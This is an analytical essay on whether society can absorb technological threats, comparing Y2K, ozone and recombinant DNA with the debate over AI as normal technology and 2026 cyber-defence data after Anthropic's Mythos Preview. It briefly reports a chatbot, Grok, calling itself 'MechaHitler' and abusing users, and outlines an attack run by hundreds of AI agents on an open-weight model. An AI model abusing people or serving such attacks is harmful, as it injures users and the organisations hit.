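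Very few computer systems failed because of the Y2K bug. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs, and sceptics have asked ever since whether the spending was necessary. Their best evidence is that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less and also had little trouble. Many small American firms waited and fixed whatever broke. But the countries that spent less also relied less on computers, and they could use software that others had already repaired. Banks and telephone companies could not have waited as the small firms did, because their systems had to stay consistent with one another every second.

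The large systems therefore had few failures mostly because engineers prevented them. Elsewhere, much of the reason was that the threat was smaller than people had feared. Adaptation in the strict sense played little part, because engineers changed the software itself. One failure supports the emphasis on learning of harm promptly. A laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and wrongly told more than 150 pregnant women that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The laboratory's staff took months to notice the wrong results, whereas people notice a crashed till at once.

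### Ozone: prevention, with some luck

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed leaded petrol, also helped create chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used for decades in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. CFCs are neither poisonous nor flammable, so they were much safer in a kitchen than the ammonia they replaced. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can then destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most ultraviolet light.

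CFCs looked bad on several indicators. They stay in the air for decades, so nobody could quickly undo the damage, and the mechanism was new. Ozone levels also vary by as much as 25 percent from day to day, and most scientists thought direct measurement could not confirm a human effect until about 5 percent of the ozone had gone. Other indicators were more favorable. The threat grew slowly; at the 7 percent annual growth that American scientists considered in 1979, production would have doubled about every ten years. A few dozen companies made nearly all the CFCs, and those used in aerosols were easy to replace.

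Scientists could not yet point to visible harm, so they tested the theory piece by piece. They used weather balloons to find CFCs in the stratosphere, in the predicted amounts, and the gases thinned out higher up, as they should if sunlight was destroying them. Within about a year, as Morone and Woodhouse recount, even the industry accepted the first steps of the argument. It still wanted proof of ozone loss, and the American Chemical Society objected to "the first regulation to be based entirely on an unverified scientific prediction". But in 1977 Congress had allowed regulators to act on harm they could reasonably anticipate, so Kehoe's demand for proof did not prevail this time. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

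Then progress stalled. Most European countries did not follow, an American plan to limit total production drew about two thousand formal complaints, and by the mid-1980s worldwide releases of ozone-destroying chemicals were back at their earlier peak. Morone and Woodhouse thought effective international action "improbable". But in 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic base had fallen by around 40 percent each spring, which no model had predicted. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed first to halve CFC production and later to end it, and manufacturers found they could make money from substitutes.

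The United Nations' scientific panel expects ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. The threat was large: in a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA, a world without the treaty lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065. Prevention explains most of the outcome, but luck helped. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, observed that if industry had happened to base its products on bromine, the world would probably have had a catastrophic ozone hole in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

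### Recombinant DNA: mostly a small threat

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that an altered bacterium might escape and start an epidemic, and in 1974 they asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, banned six classes of experiment and set rules for the rest. More dangerous work required stricter laboratory precautions, up to airlocks and decontaminated air. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, usually a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, that could hardly survive outside the lab.

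In 1974, nobody could have honestly scored half the list, because nobody knew whether the research could cause harm, let alone whether a first harm could be repaired. So the NIH and its advisers tried to find out. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, all of which died within days. Over two years, the strain never appeared in the stools of 64 people who worked with it. Researchers also deliberately tried to make something dangerous by putting a virus's DNA into the bacteria, which they then gave to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused any illness, and it did so less often than the virus alone.

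The results left some questions open. People taking antibiotics may be easier for the bacteria to colonise, and critics pointed out that the one successful infection had used a route that did not exist before. But the NIH relaxed its rules gradually as evidence came in, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any class of experiment. The caution did not hold the field back for long, since American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria that same year. Wildavsky's complaint about trial without error fits this episode poorly, because the NIH had limited the harm that errors could do and then let the trials go ahead.

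The outcome of that period's experiments is probably better explained by a small threat than by adaptation or prevention. Parson is less sure. He writes that so little was known at the start that one could still see the decision to proceed as a dangerous step that happened to turn out well. That would be a strong objection if the only evidence were that no epidemic followed. The feeding trials and the experiments on mice are stronger evidence than the absence of an epidemic, because either could have shown that the fears were justified.

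## What is the best case that AI threats will be absorbed too?

The most developed case for expecting society to cope with AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world profoundly, but over decades. They think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis.

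Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one argument about the economy and another about safety. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that the two hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other. In 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs but not about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Slow adoption

A new AI model changes nothing in a hospital until somebody builds a product around it, the hospital buys the product and the staff change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each of these steps can only happen so fast, however quickly the models improve. Their main example is electricity, which barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they had rearranged their buildings around production lines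 and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Caution slows adoption further where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped review about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. More complex systems can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly flagging infections that doctors had already noticed.

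Adoption also looks less dramatic when it is measured by how much people use a tool. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Employment has held up too. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reported in 2025 that the clinic had hired 55 percent more radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton forecast the profession's decline. In May 2026 Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, found that economic growth in the United States was average and unemployment was still under 5 percent. Six months later Lee Vinsel, who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring.

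Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They think Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most careful users, while the boldest ones set the pace. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and abused people for hours. The company took Grok down but soon restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. They also cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys often count routine uses. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier.

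The AI Futures Project makes a stronger objection. In its forecasts, the important users of AI are the AI companies themselves, the government and the armed forces, none of which has to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Slow adoption is therefore reassuring about harms from ordinary use, such as job losses, because officials would probably have years to notice and respond, but it is much less reassuring about what an AI company might do with its own models in its own research.

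### Misuse and the bug-finding precedent

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that criminals can use AI without first reorganising a company. Their hopes about misuse rest instead on society's resilience and the offence-defence balance (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability).

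They doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts, then write a friendly email. Neither request is harmful by itself, and neither shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The main defences should therefore be where the attack arrives, such as mail filters, browser warnings and limits on what a stolen account can open. An attacker making a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker used AI.

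Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is automated bug-finding. A "fuzzer" is a program that feeds huge numbers of odd inputs to other software and records which ones make it crash. Another technique, symbolic execution, treats the inputs as unknowns, like $x$ in algebra, and works out which values would make the software misbehave. Such tools have been "superhuman" for years, in that they search for flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them free, including criminals, but defenders gained more from them. Organisations working on defence paid for much of their development, and software companies could use them more effectively because they had deeper access to their own code. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models, which build on these tools, should call for extraordinary measures when society has already absorbed such a large jump in ability.

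This is a much better precedent than coffee or Google Glass, because it concerns the same kind of harm and the same defenders. But it has two weaknesses. One is that defenders benefited from a shortage of skilled attackers, because a fuzzer typically finds a crash that someone with scarce skills then has to turn into a working attack. In *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues* (Krugman, 2026), the technology analyst Azeem Azhar says that AI models can now find many flaws quickly and combine them, which he calls "a new regime".

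The precedent is also better evidence about software companies than about their customers. During the early worm outbreaks, patches usually existed but too few people had installed them. Finding bugs faster does not make a hospital install patches sooner. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They want public money for testing those systems with AI and rewards for people who report flaws in them.

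Thompson, setting out Kapoor and Narayanan's view, counts arms races between attack and defence among the normal effects of technology. Locks and lockpicks, or viruses and antivirus software, reach a new equilibrium without destroying the world. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, doubts that this will happen by itself. He argues that if AI-designed attacks keep growing exponentially, defenders with traditional tools will have to increase their investment just as fast. Defenders who close a fixed share of a gap while the threat keeps doubling face the same problem. Blank hopes that AI-driven defence will create a new equilibrium, and Kapoor and Narayanan rely on much the same outcome. Their case is therefore strongest where the same model speeds up every step of a defender's work, including installing the fix on vulnerable machines.

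### The case against restricting access

Thompson thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. For Kapoor and Narayanan, how extraordinary a measure is depends on how much it restricts people before harm has appeared, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They want a stronger justification for such measures, especially when a less restrictive one could deal with the same risk, but they don't rule them out.

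Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation mainly because they think it could not last. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly, but governments could enforce them to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The basic methods are public, and they put the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months at most. To keep a capability scarce for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and then ordinary paid access to the best models. It might face the same choice again with the next powerful digital technology.

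They also point to past controls that would have hurt defenders. The American government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Scarcity can also make a society fragile. If most products rely on a few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it everywhere that model is used, as the worms did with Windows. If a government relies on keeping a capability rare, a stolen model or a cheaper training method could spread it before anyone has prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their employees have the deep access needed for some safety research.

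The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading powerful AI makes it easier to respond to surprises. A government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after an attack, for example, would surely find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Concentration helps when the organisations at the centre are competent and willing to act. The history of spam supports both sides. Defenders benefited because spammers relied on a few banks and most users on a few email providers, but a serious failure at one of those providers would affect a large share of the world's users.

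Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge weak points in their plan and do not expect a smooth transition. They recall that during the early internet attacks, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together and officials to warn thousands of organisations quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan say the American federal government is not known for doing these things well. By May 2026 it had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

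Their argument gives good reasons to think society could absorb AI misuse if governments and companies invested heavily in defence, but the record they describe gives little reason to assume that investment will happen. Anyone who cites the argument to show that AI needs no special effort has misread it.

### Buying time

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed a way to combine limited delay with resilience in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). When a dangerous capability first appears, it is expensive and only a few companies have it. Costs then fall and other developers catch up. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use it to prepare for the capability to become widely available, instead of trying to stop it from spreading.

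Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this position. They think testing models before release could give defenders time, and they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient on its own. The Anthropic programme gave selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking skills so they could secure their software.

A buffer is only useful if defenders can finish preparing before it ends. Suppose widely available models catch up after four months. A software company that can fix its products in two weeks has plenty of time, but a hospital that needs six months to install the fixes will be exposed for two months. Before WannaCry, 59 days were not enough for many hospitals to install the fix. Passing a law on screening DNA orders or building a vaccine factory could take years. And if a new dangerous capability appears every four months and a defender needs six months of work to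 prepare for each one, the backlog grows by two months of work every time.

The buffer begins when the capability exists, whether or not anyone outside the company knows about it. If the developer misses the danger in testing or keeps the results to itself, defenders lose part of that time. Toner's proposal therefore depends on good testing and prompt disclosure as well as on delay.

AI companies have a related policy called iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly capable systems step by step so that people can adjust to each one. OpenAI explained its reasons in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap, and it treated even weak systems with great caution. In 2019, for example, it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over about nine months. By 2025 it expected a continuous series of more useful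 systems, and argued that the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. It also wanted to give society time to adapt and to let people benefit from AI.

Iterative deployment is close to Lindblom's method of small steps, and it depends just as heavily on being able to correct mistakes. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. Competition may also push the company to release its next system before anyone understands the last. And iterative deployment gives the public no practice with a stronger model that a company keeps for its own research.

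Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project agree that having many chances to learn from mistakes would be best, but they also want to prepare for a world with "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". That risk is highly capable AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control this danger through many layers of outside safeguards. If attackers and defenders both depend on AI systems that pursue unintended goals, giving defenders better AI may not help.

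### Disagreements about facts

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues). They agreed that AI would be broadly normal until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the results would not be normal at all. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and when such systems will exist. The three signatories from the AI Futures side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

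Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can create strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which is slow. An AI system can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because their makers could not let them crash freely. Alexander and his colleagues reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They think self-driving cars took so long because AI systems still learn inefficiently from experience, which could change.

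Self-improvement could settle the question sooner. If AI systems learned to build better AI systems, and those built better ones, progress might speed up sharply. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said his framework holds "unless and until" such a break occurs. He takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried, because he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of self-improving AI by 2028 at 60 percent. Clark's company is building the technology, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. Someone who shares his estimate cannot take much comfort from a framework that might stop applying within two years.

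Other factual questions should become easier to answer with time. Researchers can measure how far open-weight models trail the best ones, how quickly organisations fix flaws, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor have also made two testable predictions. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

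### Disagreements about the burden of proof

More data will not fully settle the dispute, because the two sides start from different default assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will follow the patterns of earlier technologies "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". They call catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They also distrust attempts to weigh such risks by multiplying probability by damage, because there are no similar past events and no precise model from which to estimate the probability. They believe a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

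The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor do not call nuclear war speculative, even though it has no precise model either. The middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 between 16 and 40 percent. Alexander and his colleagues also recall early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described "base-raters" who saw COVID-19 cases growing exponentially but doubted the worst forecasts because the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The comparison is a little convenient, because the pandemic did arrive, and Alexander and his colleagues concede that other scares came to nothing. But they are right that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is different from having evidence that it is safe.

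The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that it was once reasonable to assume AI could not do a given task until someone proved otherwise, but that doubters should now have to explain why AI can't do it. This is persuasive about what AI systems can do, but it does not show whether the resulting harm would outpace society's defences, since more capable AI could help defenders too.

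Waiting for evidence is risky if the first clear evidence is a catastrophe, but acting on suspicion can deprive people of useful technology and give governments powers that are hard to take back. The choice between them matters most for expensive or coercive measures, such as licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Both camps already support independent audits, whistleblower protection and disclosure of safety measures, which would be useful whoever is right. Briefly delaying a risky release so defenders can prepare is also fairly modest. Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary testing before release relatively low on their scale of extraordinary measures, so a government could justify it with much weaker evidence than a ban would need.

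## Has cyber defence kept up with AI in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before other developers built a similar model. The months since have been a test of the adaptation cycle, and one that is better measured than most, because several organisations count how many flaws defenders find, how many they fix and how soon attackers use the rest. Nearly all of these organisations sell security products or services, and Anthropic sells the model, so their figures should be treated with some caution.

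### More flaws than people can fix

Glasswing began with twelve large technology partners, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. About a month later the partners had found over ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

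Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found there, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded the count as of May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
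| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Nobody has yet checked most of the possible flaws. Six outside security firms try to reproduce each flaw they receive, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and found 94 percent of them real. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them. It counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainers release a fix, even if users have not installed it.

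The share of fixed flaws doubled in those five months, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers fixed 532, so the number still open rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The fraud team at the imaginary bank had the same problem, blocking more frauds every month but still falling behind. In that model's terms, maintainers closed only about 3 percent of the open reports a month, and at that pace the backlog would keep growing towards roughly 20,000. The danger should grow more slowly than the number of open flaws if maintainers fix the worst ones first.

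In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of fixes. Most reports were still within the 90 days that researchers usually allow before publishing a flaw, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded, with a few asking Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day rule explains less of the November figure. Even if every fix had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, maintainers would have repaired only 39 percent in more than five months. Companies working on their own code were much quicker, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model.

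Some security experts distrust these numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, pointed out that in September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its detailed ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about exploited flaws. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the findings but complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

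### How large was the jump?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. After finding a flaw, an attacker must still work out how to use it to gain control or access. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

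Epoch AI found the gain in detecting flaws much harder to judge. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the surge may partly reflect more searching rather than better searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview then flagged five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that its practical advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better, which saves scarce human time.

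This weakens the bug-finding precedent somewhat, because Mythos Preview improved most clearly at turning flaws into working attacks, the step that used to require rare skill from criminals.

### Attackers need days and organisations need weeks

How much harm a software flaw causes depends largely on how quickly attackers exploit it and how quickly organisations install the fix. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, has for years estimated how long attackers take, counting from the release of a patch. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before a patch existed. Verizon, which sells network and security services, measures how long organisations take to fix flaws that the American government lists as known to be exploited.

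| Year | Average time from patch to exploitation (Mandiant) | Median time to fix a known-exploited flaw (Verizon) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days | – |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | – |
| 2023 | 5 days | – |
| 2024 | −1 day | 32 days |
| 2025 | −7 days | 43 days |

The Mandiant figures come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* and, for the middle years, its *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. They make patching look more hopeless than it is. Of 138 exploited flaws from 2023, attackers had used 97 before a patch existed. A larger share of such cases lowers the average time to exploitation, even if attackers take just as long to exploit flaws that already have a patch. Rapid patching still helps a great deal with those flaws.

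AI explains little of the trend up to 2025. Exploitation times were shrinking years before models could write working attacks, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human and systemic failures. Patching also slowed too early for AI to explain much of it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), whose data end in late 2025, finds that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the known-exploited flaws on their systems, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that fixes rose by about 30 percent, but the instances of flaws needing a fix rose by 78 percent.

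The 2026 figures come from different companies and do not fit together neatly:

- **Exploitation.** The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. Rapid7, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, found that 71 percent of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of disclosure, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.
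- **Patching.** The credit-rating company Moody's put the median time to patch a known-exploited flaw at 87 days, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

VulnCheck's 80 days and Rapid7's week probably differ because the companies counted different flaws, some of which attackers first use long after publication. Verizon's 43 days and Moody's 87 cover different organisations, so they don't show that patching times doubled in a year. But both companies found that organisations typically take more than a month to fix a flaw that attackers are known to be using. The American cyber agency CISA now advises fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

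### Have attacks surged?

In the first half of 2026, defenders and researchers published far more flaws than before, but attackers did not exploit many more. Garrity counted 45 percent more published flaws than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more exploited ones. About 200 were attacked within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. He also traced 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the usual rate. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), the share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication rose from 24 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2025. It fell back to 23 percent in the first half of 2026.

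Defenders have gained in other ways too. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. At one bank in the Glasswing programme, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, judged that most of attackers' AI use in the first half of the year added to existing methods instead of replacing them.

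It is too early to call this a success. Evidence of exploitation often surfaces months after a flaw is published, and the half-year figures cover less than three months after the Mythos announcement. On 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace at which flaws are exploited, as well as the pace at which they are discovered.

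### How long is the buffer?

Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos Preview. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If they work, ordinary customers get most of the benefit and criminals still cannot get the full hacking skills. The adaptation buffer then lasts until somebody releases an open-weight model of the same strength, because users can strip out such a model's safeguards.

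If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, as Epoch estimates, a typical leading model would catch up in about November 2026, but it could be any time from July 2026 to May 2027. Open-weight models trail by a few more months, which suggests a buffer of around ten months, ending in early 2027. This rough estimate could easily be off by half a year, and faster progress would shorten the buffer.

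Weaker models are already good enough for some attacks. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 31 August, 146 days after the Mythos announcement. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, against a program that manages printers, four days after two flaws in it became public. The agents broke into the first victim within four hours. The account appears in the newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in security companies, but the count of victims comes from the security firm GreyNoise, which eventually found 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries.

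The attackers in that campaign only needed a model that could exploit published flaws before people installed the fix, not one that could discover unknown flaws. A buffer gives little protection against this. An organisation that takes 87 days to install a fix will be exposed for most of that time whenever a new flaw is published.

### Who is being left behind?

Half of the 395 victims were schools. Schools rarely have anyone who can test and install a patch within four days, and few can pay for a service to do it. Verizon's report likewise finds that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, disproportionately hits small businesses, though they have fewer resources to deal with it. Many small businesses run their websites on content management systems such as WordPress. These systems and their plugins accounted for a third of the flaws that VulnCheck newly recorded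 as exploited in the first half of 2026.

Large companies have generally done better. Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, interviewed security consultants, who said that boards of directors were finally listening but that progress varied widely between organisations. Accenture's clients at first mostly wanted to patch faster. Six months later, most wanted to rethink their whole approach, and more were interested in finding out which of their systems an attacker could reach. This change is sensible, but Accenture has a financial interest in it because clients pay it to do this work.

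Volunteer maintainers are in the most awkward position, because much larger organisations depend on their work. AI tools have brought them many reports of real flaws, along with a flood of worthless ones. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the backlog forced curl and a bounty scheme at HackerOne to close their reporting programmes. That cuts off some of the feedback that repairs depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

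A company that protects its own systems well can still be breached through a careless supplier. Suppliers played a part in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data. In a separate analysis of suppliers' cloud accounts, Verizon found that only 23 percent of suppliers had fully fixed missing or badly configured login protection.

### Changing encryption takes much longer

AI also produced discoveries about encryption, where defenders take years to respond. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography. These encryption methods rely on hard problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers designed them to withstand quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice methods. The other describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial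 time. This means its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than the exponential growth that would make large problems infeasible to solve.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging secret keys and for digital signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST, the agency that issues them, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident.

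The encryption most people use today may face a more pressing problem, but the public knows very little about it. The Record reported in December that Britain's cyber agency had confirmed that there were unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, separate from the lattice papers. American officials had urged a faster switch to new methods that week because of these discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The New York Times, the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because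 nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

Secrecy may give organisations some time, but they need a lot of it to change their encryption. NIST began looking for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. In March 2025 the British agency advised organisations to finish switching to such methods by 2035. Replacing SHA-1, a method for producing digital fingerprints of data, is taking even longer. Researchers found a serious weakness in it in 2005, and NIST plans to retire it fully only at the end of 2030. Changing encryption is slow because it is built into bank cards, cars, satellites and factory equipment, and two machines can use a new method only if both support it.

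The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as a simple inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years a secret must last, $y$ the number of years until an organisation has changed its encryption, and $z$ the number of years until someone can break the old kind. Some secrets will leak if

$$x + y > z$$

If a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and the hospital takes nine years to replace its old encryption, that encryption must hold for 29 years. A spy can record the hospital's traffic now and decrypt it later. No patch can protect traffic that has already been recorded, so waiting for the first visible harm would be a poor strategy.

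NIST has kept some alternatives in case lattice methods prove weaker than expected. In 2024 it approved a signature method based on different mathematics, and in 2025 it chose a backup for ML-KEM. This follows Collingridge's advice to avoid relying on a single technology that would be hard to replace.

### Scoring the two cases

| Indicator | Software flaws | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| First hit repairable | Partly. Victims can rebuild computers but cannot recall stolen data | No. Recorded messages stay readable |
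| Harm seen and traced soon | Partly. Victims take a median of 14 days to notice an intruder | No. Decrypting a copied message leaves no trace |
| Response faster than threat | No. Exploitation often starts within days, and patching takes weeks | Unclear. The change takes years, and outsiders cannot tell how close an attack is |
| Workable defence | Yes. Patches work once people install them | Partly. Replacements exist but are young |
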